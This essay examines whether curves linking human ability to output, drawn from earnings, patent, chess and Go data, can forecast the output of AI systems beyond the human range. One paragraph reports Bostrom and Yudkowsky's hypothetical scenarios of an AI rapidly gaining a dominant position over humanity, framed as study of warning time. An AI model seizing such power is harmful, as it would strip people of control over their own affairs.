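# Can Human Ability Curves Predict What AI Beyond the Human Range Will Produce?

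## The argument from human ability to AI output

People differ in how well they reason, learn and solve problems, and in how much they get done at work. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring how far the first difference explains the second, mostly to help employers choose staff or to explain why some people earn more than others. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used these findings to ask how much research, money or military strength a machine more able than any person would produce. Because people are the workers with the longest record to study, some of these writers look at how output rises from the average worker to the best one and extend that trend to the machine. Others think the trend changes beyond the human range, or that it holds only for people and is no guide to machines.

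### Ability, output and the curve between them

Ability means how well a person or system performs cognitive tasks, as measured by a test or rating such as an IQ score. Output means the amount or value of what that person or system produces, such as sales, papers, inventions or games won.

Researchers usually express ability in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of spread. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 84% of people score less than one SD above the mean, and 99.9% score less than 3.1 SDs above it. Most IQ tests set the mean at 100 and the SD at 15, so those two points are scores of 115 and about 147.

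An ability-output curve is a graph of the average output of people at each level of ability, and it can take several shapes.

The curve may be a straight line, so that each step of ability adds the same amount of output. Much hiring practice rests on this assumption. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), a paper on personality and job performance, points out that an employer who ranks applicants by test score and hires from the top down assumes a straight line.

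On a convex curve, each further step of ability adds more than the last. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI and productivity, gives a reason to expect this in complex work. A weak programmer may split a project into twice as many steps as it needs and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. With a third layer of planning and the same handicap, it would take eight times as long. The essay also describes a puzzle in which two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One solver finds the fly's total distance by adding up an infinite series of ever shorter trips. Another notices that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

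The curve may instead flatten. A crane operator needs skill, but past a certain point the crane's speed limits the work, and a better operator moves hardly any more steel.

Suppose the average worker produces 100 units and a worker one SD more able produces 124. On the straight curve, each further SD adds another 24 units. On the convex curve, each SD multiplies output by 1.24. On the flattening curve, each SD closes 24% of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 200.

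| Ability | Straight | Convex | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| +1 SD | 124 | 124 | 124 |
| +2 SD | 148 | 154 | 142 |
| +3 SD | 172 | 191 | 156 |
| +10 SD | 340 | 859 | 194 |

At two SDs the curves are within 12 units of each other, a gap that noisy data on real workers could easily hide. Most studies of people can reach only about three SDs, since hardly anyone scores higher. The last row extrapolates to ten SDs, outside the range of the cases used to fit the curves. There the convex curve gives more than four times the output of the flattening one, and because no person scores that high, data on people can't show which is right.

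### The evidence from people

Most of the human evidence concerns how widely output varies between workers. Fewer studies compare output, or a proxy such as pay, with test scores, and only these can show the curve relating ability to output.

The physicist Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted scientific publications and found that some researchers produced them at least fifty times as fast as others. He remarked that this gap is far larger than the differences in simpler acts, such as running a mile. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts the fastest runners at about four times the speed of mediocre ones over that distance. But Shockley's factor of fifty measures only output, and a count of papers cannot separate ability from persistence, good equipment, luck or a habit of publishing early.

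Workers' output varies more in more complex jobs. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) corrected data on employee output for measurement error and for range restriction, the narrowing that occurs when a sample leaves out part of the full range of workers. After these corrections, a worker one SD above average in output produced about 19% more than the average worker in jobs of low complexity, 32% more in jobs of medium complexity, 48% more in highly complex jobs, and considerably more than that in sales.

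Turning that into an ability-output curve also requires the correlation between test scores and output, which measures how closely one follows the other. If the curve is a straight line, one SD of ability adds the correlation multiplied by the SD of output. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, one SD of ability in a complex job would add half of 48%, or 24% of average output, which is the step in the table above. Because this calculation assumes a straight line, the result of Hunter and colleagues is not evidence of convexity within a job. It suggests that the line is steeper in harder jobs, if the correlation is about the same in every kind of work.

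In some fields a few people account for most of what everyone produces. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists citations, media sales and start-up profits among the measures where the top tenth of performers produce between a third and nearly all of the total. The most extreme case is a sample of start-ups from the investment programme Y Combinator, in which about 1% of founders held 80% of the equity. Performance in many regular jobs is much more even. A convex curve would produce lopsided totals like these from a bell curve of ability, but so would luck, or a market in which buyers all choose the same few products.

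Patents are a kind of output, and they can be compared with ability in countries that test nearly all their young men. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites work by Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen, who combined Finnish patent filings with the scores of military conscripts. About 7% of the men with the highest score on the visuospatial part of the test, which resembles a standard IQ test, were inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median. The share rose all the way up the scale. This is good evidence that the curve is steep near the top, but it counts only inventors and doesn't account for how many inventions each man made or what they were worth.

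The data on earnings are richer, and researchers disagree about them. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish records on 59,000 men who had taken a compulsory conscription test. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker levelling. In announcing the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) reported the view that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role at the top. It also noted that the study covered one country, only men and only cognitive skills.

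Terviö repeated the exercise on Finnish conscripts born between 1962 and 1974, in a draft he marked as very preliminary, and found no plateau. His graph looks much like the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but above that point average ability climbs faster and faster. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored on average 8 percentiles higher on the test than men at the 80th, and men in the top percentile scored a further 12 percentiles higher. Terviö's wage data blurred differences within the top 1% of wages, but that should have made the end of the curve look flatter, so it is unlikely to explain the steepening. He considered several explanations for the difference from Sweden, including that the two countries separate earnings from capital income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, but he called the difference a mystery.

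Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö published a fuller reply in the same journal as the Swedish study, adding Norway and covering over 350,000 men in each country. In *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*, Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) released the files for repeating the analysis. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), describes a convex relationship between test scores and earnings in both countries. The top percentile of earners scored about one SD above median earners, who scored only about half an SD above the bottom percentile. Some high scorers earned very little, but almost no top earners had the lowest scores.

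Both sides of this dispute mostly plot the average ability of people at each level of pay, but a forecast about AI needs the results of people at each level of ability. The two curves can look quite different. If one in ten of the 100 highest scorers among 10,000 workers becomes a top earner, and one in a hundred of the other 9,900 does, the top earners will be 10 high scorers and 99 others. Their average ability will look unremarkable, even though high scorers were ten times as likely to become top earners. The Swedish plateau could therefore occur even if pay rises steeply with ability.

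Terviö also plotted earnings against ability. A man's expected earnings rank rises almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability and slightly faster above that. The steepening is clearer when earnings are measured in euros. Men in the top percentile of cognitive scores had wages in the top 1% of all wage earners in 11% of the years between ages 35 and 45. These results call for some caution because Terviö weighted the parts of the test to best predict later earnings, so his measure of ability already depends on pay.

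Pay is not output, since a salary also depends on bargaining, luck and the kind of market an employer sells into.

### From people to machines

To get from these findings to a forecast about AI, the argument needs four premises.

1. People and AI systems share a scale. A person's position in SDs is a position within a population of people, and the argument has to place a machine on that same line. Some definitions of intelligence aim to cover both. Legg and Hutter's, which Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, adopts, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".
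2. One score describes an AI. Reading output off a curve requires a single point on the horizontal axis. A system that far outdoes people at arithmetic and does worse than they do at running a long project would need one number that covers both.
3. The curve keeps its shape past the best person. If output was convex up to three SDs, it must go on being convex beyond them.
4. The output of one individual is the right quantity. The human curves describe single workers, while the owner of an AI system may run thousands of copies at once, so the forecast must either concern one copy or say how copies add up.

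Someone who accepts all four premises can rate a new system, find its place on the axis and read off what it will produce. Rejecting any one of them breaks the forecast. Without a shared scale, the system can't be placed on the axis at all. If only the third premise fails, it can still be placed, but its output could be far above or below the extended curve.

The shape of the curve affects whether a small cognitive lead could decide a struggle for economic or military power. Suppose two rival developers have systems at ten and eleven SDs on the invented curves. On the straight curve, the leader produces 364 units against 340, an advantage of 7%. On the flattening curve, the advantage is under 1%. On the convex curve, it is 24%, or 1,066 units against 859, and the difference is about the output of two average people. In an ordinary market, that edge would give a company a good year. In a contest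 with a single winner, such as a patent race or a war, it could settle the outcome, and a leader who used the extra output to improve the system might pull further ahead.

That possibility affects how much warning people would get. Sotala notes that Bostrom (2014) and Yudkowsky (2008), who write about the risks of advanced AI, each describe hypothetical scenarios in which an AI rapidly gains a dominant position over humanity. Sotala writes that if AI systems can become that powerful before people can react, managing them requires a very different approach than if their capabilities grow gradually over decades.

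Views on what the human curve implies fall into three broad groups. Writers in the first group expect the curve to carry over to machines and to steepen. Second Thoughts expects a fairly steep relation between an AI's ability and its performance, because advantages compound through every layer of a complex task, and expects the largest effects on difficult, novel problems such as those at the frontier of science. But the essay gives no firm estimate of the effect's size. In work on AI itself, it says, a system beyond human ability might have an advantage of three times or a thousand times.

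Others expect the curve to flatten. Sotala summarises an argument from Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) that, because the world is unpredictable, a more intelligent system must at some point weigh vastly more possibilities, using exponentially more resources for little extra benefit. Weather forecasting is an example, because small errors in the starting measurements grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but argues that humans are nowhere near them, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

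AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the human curve is uninformative. Its argument was about how fast AI will progress, but the same reasoning applies to how much an AI will produce. People would differ in ability whatever the underlying facts about intelligence, so the existence of these differences is weak evidence about anything else. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it work worse, but the damage doesn't show how hard it would be to build a better machine. AI Impacts acknowledges that knowing what causes the differences would help. For example, if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest that larger AI systems will also perform much better.

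## How wide the human range is, and what made it that wide

Data on people are most useful for forecasting AI if human ability covers a large part of the scale that machines will move along. If the human range is narrow, a curve fitted to people covers little of that scale, and a machine that reaches human level could soon be far beyond it. A machine will take longer to pass through a wider range. Writers on AI have argued for years about how wide the range is, partly because they measure it in different ways.

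### Three ways to measure the range

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow range in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws a scale of intelligence that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost at the same point, and continues far to the right. It replaces the scale he says everyday life suggests, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argues that because both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

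The blogger Scott Alexander put numbers on Yudkowsky's view in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and Einstein needed no further evolution. Alexander therefore put rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and the average person at 98 on a scale with Einstein at 100.

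In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) reports Bostrom's suggestion that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people in virtually all areas. This is a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, so someone could accept it and still think the range below him is wide.

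AI Impacts measures the range by performance instead of anatomy, and finds it wide. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. At most tasks some people can do nothing at all, so human performance starts at the bottom of the possible scale. A wide range of performance is compatible with Yudkowsky's point that human brains have nearly identical designs. Runners' bodies are also nearly identical in design, yet the worst runners are far slower than the best.

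For a forecast, the most important measure of the human range is how much engineering work it takes to bring a machine from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best. We can't determine this from how similar human brains are or how widely human performance varies.

Even when people agree on a measurement, they can disagree about which gap is larger. In a later Slate Star Codex post, Alexander looks at the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio, a factor of five against a factor of three, but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction, five units against two.

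### How long machines took to cross it

One way to estimate the engineering effort is to look at how long AI took to go from human beginner level to the level of the best player, as AI Impacts did for two board games.

| Game | Program at beginner level | Program past the best person | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). They rely on Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating by 2020 was 2882. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall, so AI Impacts used the later date.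 The evidence for the start date is much weaker, because it comes from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) bases its start date partly on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading early Go programs. The end date is firmer. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

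These totals hide large changes in speed. Alexander points out that in September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Programs took decades to get from beginner to strong amateur, then reached the top within months.

The choice of games may also bias the result. Most of the cases AI Impacts examined are board games, and it acknowledges that other fields may differ. Readers of Alexander's post added that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance. So at any given time, these contests are more likely to be in fields where the human range is wide and machines take a long time to cross it.

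AI has crossed some parts of the human range much faster. AI Impacts estimates that programs took only two or three years to go from the level of the weaker Jeopardy champions to beyond the best, a point that IBM's Watson reached in 2011 when it beat Ken Jennings. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay on culture and AI, notes that AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, surpassed within days what people had learned about Go over centuries.

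The quiz programs crossed only the top of the human range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing all of it would have taken them at least a decade. AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole range in a few days of training, but those days followed decades of work on Go programs, so they show how fast one program learned, not how much effort it took to build. According to the essay, the speed also depended on self-play, which gave the program almost unlimited data, and no similar supply of data exists outside such games.

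Calendar time is also an imperfect measure of effort. If computing power doubled every two years from 1957 to 2006, the machines at the end had more than 20 million times the power of those at the start. By that measure the human range in chess was very wide, and programs crossed it in 49 years largely because hardware improved so quickly, though programmers also found better methods. A developer who multiplies spending on computing every year can cross a wide range quickly, so a fast crossing is weak evidence that the range was narrow.

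### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two views

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and then the chess and Go records too, so he considered several theories that might reconcile them.

One theory is that people use only a little of their brains' power on tasks such as chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of the game's blocks, and it does only a couple of operations per second. A weak chess player's brain may be working in a similarly roundabout way, while a master gets closer to the full power of the same kind of brain. This would explain why people with similar brains differ so widely at chess. But Alexander doubts the theory because driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, such as recognising objects and coordinating movement, and the human range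 seemed wide there too. At the time, self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considers whether machines stay within the human range because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. He thinks this is true, but he is surprised that the average would fall inside the human range so often.

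The last theory is that the human range is wide. Mice might score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans would then be so far ahead of other animals that even a badly impaired person could remain well above a chimpanzee, and a steadily improving machine would spend most of its time within the human range. Alexander thinks this theory fits the data but finds it hard to believe. He offers whales as a precedent. They account for most of the variation in size among animals because, once they evolved a way to grow bigger, they kept getting bigger.

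Alexander's figures on brain size give the theory only modest support. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, against 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. He says the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, but the first gap is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is at least 550. He also notes that brain size probably understates how much people vary, since most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

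Alexander put the village idiot at 90% of Einstein's score in the FAQ and at 25% in this post. He had changed the scale without learning anything new about either man. The first scale follows evolutionary time and the second is meant to fit the performance of machines, and neither independently measures the distance between two minds. The first scale alone can't establish that AI must quickly pass from average to genius, and the second can't show that the passage will be slow in fields other than the games that inspired it.

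### What makes people differ

AI Impacts' main explanation for the spread is harmful mutations. Every generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes them because their carriers have fewer children on average. The number in circulation levels off when selection removes them as fast as new ones appear.

In a simplified model, a gene picks up a harmful mutation in a fraction u of its copies each generation, and each harmful copy lowers its carrier's expected number of children by a fraction s. If a share q of all copies is harmful, mutation adds about u to that share each generation and selection removes about q × s. These balance when q = u/s. If u is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1%, one copy in 1,000 is harmful. If 10,000 such genes affect the brain, the average person, who has two copies of each, carries 20 harmful copies. Because inheritance is random, most people would carry between 11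 and 29.

If every copy of a harmful mutation lowered a person's ability by the same amount and nothing else made people differ, ability would follow a bell curve, as IQ scores do. The curve would end about 4.5 SDs above the average, where a person has no harmful copies at all. About one person in 500 million would have none. A forecaster who extended the human ability-output curve to ten SDs would be predicting the output of an impossible person, one with about 25 fewer harmful copies than zero.

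AI Impacts' *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* illustrates one explanation with 100 identical machines that make widgets. Someone breaks a different random part in each one. Some machines stop, some slow down, some fail now and then, and some are unaffected because the part didn't matter. Output now varies widely, though the machines are still nearly identical. Repairs would return them all to their original speed but could not make any of them faster than that.

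Not all human variation is damage, though. Many genetic differences may simply raise or lower an ability, and nobody has the better form of every one. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 SDs above the average. A simple model gives the same figure. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants each come in a better and a worse form, equally common and with equal effects. The average person has 5,000 of the better forms, and the SD is 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 SDs.

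On this model, the human range is a small part of what brains of roughly the present design could do. But the model assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever occurred in a person, and extending the ability-output curve requires the same kind of assumption. If most human variation is damage, the human slope is little evidence about machines that surpass people, but if most of it comes from features of the brain that nobody has at their limit, the slope at least shows the value of changes that could go further.

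The body sets other limits on the human range. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. *Limits to Learning* describes painful childbirth and the early birth of human babies as side effects of our enlarged brains. None of these limits applies to a computer. One reader, commenting on the economist Bryan Caplan's sceptical Econlib post about superintelligence (2013), argued that a tenfold increase in neurons would be far outside the variation seen among people, so we can infer little from human limits about what a machine could reach. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Brundage, is less sure that size would help. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent, and Bengio suggests that AI may one day meet a wall of growing complexity that human intelligence also faces.

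### Schooling, practice and access

Many differences in ability arise after birth. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Able pupils tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate its effect. The paper therefore used studies that controlled for earlier test scores or exploited changes in school-leaving laws and cut-off dates for starting school. An extra year of education raised IQ scores by about one to five points. If the gains add up from year to year, three extra years at the middle of that range would add nine points, more than half an SD.

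*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* goes further and argues that the dispute over the range confuses learning ability with competence. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated chess player, has played for several hours a day since he was five, and most of the gap between him and a casual player comes from practice. According to the essay, people with the same background and motivation should learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. It offers no data for this, and it concedes that some people can't learn calculus however hard they try. But the distinction is useful for thinking about machines. According to the essay, AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to reach the competence of Lee Sedol, about 2,000 times as many as the 50,000 or so he has played.

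A slope measured among people can overstate how much ability alone raises output, because able people also tend to get better schools, employers and equipment. In the example in the previous section, output rose by 24% for each SD of ability. If 10 of those 24 points came from these advantages, an AI system would produce only 14% more than one that was an SD less able and had the same data and equipment. The Finnish figures on inventors have the same problem. Conscripts with top scores probably had a better chance of getting an engineering degree and a job at a firm with a research laboratory, and each of these would make a patent more likely. Researchers can compare people with equal schooling, but this can also remove part of the effect of ability, because schooling is one of the ways ability leads to output.

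### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go is an unusually clear case of people's performance rising without any change in their brains. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. A move that did not reduce it scored 100, and a move that reduced it by three percentage points scored 97.

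The quality of Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs, a game's first novel move, the one that departed from known sequences, scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, which closed nearly all of the gap.

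Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. About 40% of all human moves matched the program's choice, but the other 60% showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before by move 21, so players could not have learned the right answers by heart. Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line, which memorising sequences can't explain because the reply would not be part of the sequence.

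The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, because it compares periods rather than randomly chosen groups of players. It also measures quality by one program's judgement. But a flat line over 66 years followed by a sudden rise is hard to explain otherwise. The essayist Henrik Karlsson notes that the change came about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that let players explore its suggestions. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of Go games, found that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human play, but Karlsson suspects that players learned more from the large number of machine games they could now study.

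During their long plateau, professionals were closer to the limit of what anyone then knew about Go, although the plateau suggested that they were near the limit of human ability. If researchers had drawn an ability-output curve for professional players in 2015, its top end would have reflected this shared ignorance. The study reports averages, so it is unclear how much each player gained. Karlsson at first took its graph to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the past, but later withdrew the claim. Something similar may have happened in chess, where AI Impacts thinks the highest human rating is probably higher than it would have been without programs to learn from.

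### Chimpanzees and people

Some writers look outside the human range for evidence of large returns to ability, and compare people with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have the same main parts, yet only people build cities and rockets. Alexander worries that if evolution made humans so much more intelligent in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He also admits that this doesn't match the AI progress he had seen, since building a better chess program or self-driving car took a lot of work.

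The main reply is that much of the range comes from culture. *Limits to Learning* argues this, drawing on *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. People copy what others have already worked out, and each generation passes on more than it received. Arctic explorers starved in places where Inuit communities knew how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothing. The explorers' brains were no worse, but they lacked knowledge that the Inuit had built up over many generations. People 10,000 years ago also achieved far less than their brains were capable of, because nobody had yet found or passed on the knowledge they needed.

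In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 105 children aged two and a half, and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tests about the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes. The children did much better on social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This is what one would expect if the human advantage starts with learning from others and then grows. But the children still had years of brain growth ahead of them, so the result doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees would be equal in physical reasoning without culture.

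*Limits to Learning* goes too far when it concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". The ability to learn a language, or to copy a long series of steps and remember why each one matters, is itself a cognitive ability. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have absorbed only a little human culture. So the larger human brain was probably necessary for absorbing it, and the knowledge that accumulated afterwards multiplied the brain's value. Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows the combined effect of both, so it can't show what the change in the brain would have been worth alone.

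This makes the comparison a poor guide to the next step up. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which *Limits to Learning* likens to the way people learn by imitation. The model already has much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to build up, so it can't make the same gain again by becoming more able. To go beyond what people know, it would have to test new ideas, and the essay argues that most new ideas fail and that finding the few that work takes a lot of trial and error.

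## Whether people and AI systems can be measured on one scale

Scott Alexander chose the units of his intelligence scales himself, but a forecaster needs better units to predict an AI's output from a human curve. People and machines must both have a position on the scale, and a step of a given size must mean the same thing for both. IQ does badly on both counts. Some other scales do better, but each covers a narrow kind of task.

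### IQ is a rank

IQ test designers give the test to a few thousand people, rank them by how many questions they answer correctly, and convert each rank into a position on a bell curve. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample gets 115, regardless of how many questions they answered correctly. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by definition.

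A scale based on rank ends at the top-ranked person. Among the roughly 8 billion people alive, that person would be about 6.3 SDs above the mean, which is an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 SDs above the mean, a level that about one person in 10^40 would reach. No population will ever be that large, so "IQ 300" has no fixed meaning. An older definition gave the number a meaning, but only for children. IQ was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as the average 18-year-old had an IQ of 300. Test scores stop rising in early adulthood, so this ratio doesn't work for adults, and it doesn't work for machines either.

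Running speed is different because a metre per second is the same for a person and a car. Suppose adults sprint at 6 metres per second on average, with an SD of 1. A car doing 30 metres per second is 24 SDs above the mean. No human runner could be that far above the mean, but the figure is still usable because anyone can convert it back into 30 metres per second and work out that the car covers 100 kilometres in about 56 minutes.

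Some parts of an IQ test have units like this. Examiners count how many digits a person can repeat or how many words they know, and they time reactions in milliseconds. Lewis objects that these counts are only loosely related to intelligence. Most people can repeat about seven digits, and memory athletes who train to repeat hundreds don't become superhuman thinkers. An AI company can halve a model's response time by spending more on computing, but this won't improve the answers.

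Many newer tests use item response theory, which puts people and questions on the same scale. In the simplest version, a person of ability X answers a question of difficulty Y correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(Y − X)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The scale could in principle continue past the best person, since a machine may answer questions that no person can. But designers estimate a question's difficulty from how often test-takers get it right, and for questions that every person gets wrong, they have only machines' results. Lewis adds that even a perfect scale of this kind measures only the odds of answering test questions correctly, and skill at answering maths questions need not rise at the same rate as skill at maths.

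### Three readings of "nine SDs above the median"

Forecasters still describe AI systems as some number of standard deviations (SDs) above people. The AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, does this for skill at choosing research directions. But "SDs above people" has at least three meanings, and the number for the same system can differ greatly depending on which one is used.

On a hypothetical test of 200 questions, the average person gets 50 right, with an SD of 10, and an AI system gets 140 right. In a job where the average worker produces 100 units and output follows the convex curve from the first section, the system produces 191.

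If "nine SDs above" refers to rank, the system must perform at a level that only one person in about nine billion billion would reach. A ranking of everyone alive can only show that the system beats them all, which puts it at least 6.3 SDs above the mean.

If the phrase refers to raw score, the system is exactly nine SDs above the human mean, since its score of 140 is 90 points above the mean and the SD is 10. But that number depends on which questions the designers chose. If they added 100 questions that the system can answer and no person can, the human mean and SD would stay the same and the system would move to 19 SDs above the mean.

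If it refers to output, the system is at three SDs, because a worker three SDs above average also produces 191 units.

| Reading | Position of the system | Output the convex curve predicts there |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 6.3 SDs or more | 388 or more |
| Raw score | 9 SDs | 693 |
| Output | 3 SDs | 191 |

Only the output reading gives the right figure, and it does so because someone had already measured the system's output. That reading could still help predict output in a different job if a system that matches a programmer three SDs above average would also match a chemist three SDs above average. This is a reasonable guess for people, since many of the same abilities serve both jobs, but someone would have to check whether it holds for an AI system.

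### Elo ratings

Chess players and chess programs can share a scale because they can play each other. If d is a player's lead over an opponent in Elo points, that player's expected score, E, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 100 rating points raises the leader's to 0.64. With a lead of 750 rating points, 10^(−750/400) is about 0.013, so the expected score E is about 0.987, or 987 points from 1,000 games. The odds are then about 75 to 1, and every further 400 rating points multiplies them by ten. Lewis calls this a true ratio scale of winning odds, since a player who doubles in strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent.

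Human and machine chess ratings are difficult to join on one scale. AI Impacts puts the best program of July 2020 at 3558, which is 676 points above the highest human rating and gives an expected score of 0.98. But the program's rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list for machines, while the human rating comes from tournaments between people. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every program on a machine list would leave predictions about games between those programs unchanged, even though it would raise their ratings relative to people's by 500 points.

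Only games between people and programs can show where a rating list of programs sits relative to human ratings, and those games become less informative as the programs improve. A program 676 points ahead of the best person should score about 98.0 out of 100 against them, and one 750 points ahead about 98.7. A match of 100 games could hardly distinguish the two. List-keepers can instead use a chain of weaker programs, each rated against the next, but every comparison adds error. With nine comparisons and a typical error of 20 points in each, the total error would be about 60 points if the errors were independent and 180 if they were all in the same direction.

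Lewis notes that strong chess programs would keep drawing with each other from the normal starting position, so organisers start their games from unbalanced ones. A rating earned that way partly measures how well a program handles positions that human tournaments don't begin with.

A chess rating measures output directly, because the output of chess is winning games. Most work has no opponent, so a rating based on wins wouldn't measure its output directly. Lewis argues that beating another model 99.9% of the time in programming contests doesn't make a model a thousand times better at programming.

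Puzzles can also supply a common unit if testers count the actions that people and machines need, as in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average. The model's overall score was 99.9% with one harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools, and 62.7% with a neutral one. An action means the same for a person as for a machine, but the two scores don't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the harness.

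### Task length as a unit

The shared unit with the most influence on AI forecasts is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike a ranking of people, which ends at first place, a scale in hours has no upper limit. It can include a task that would take a skilled person a thousand hours, and a machine could complete such a task.

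METR's current set has 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve:

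log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

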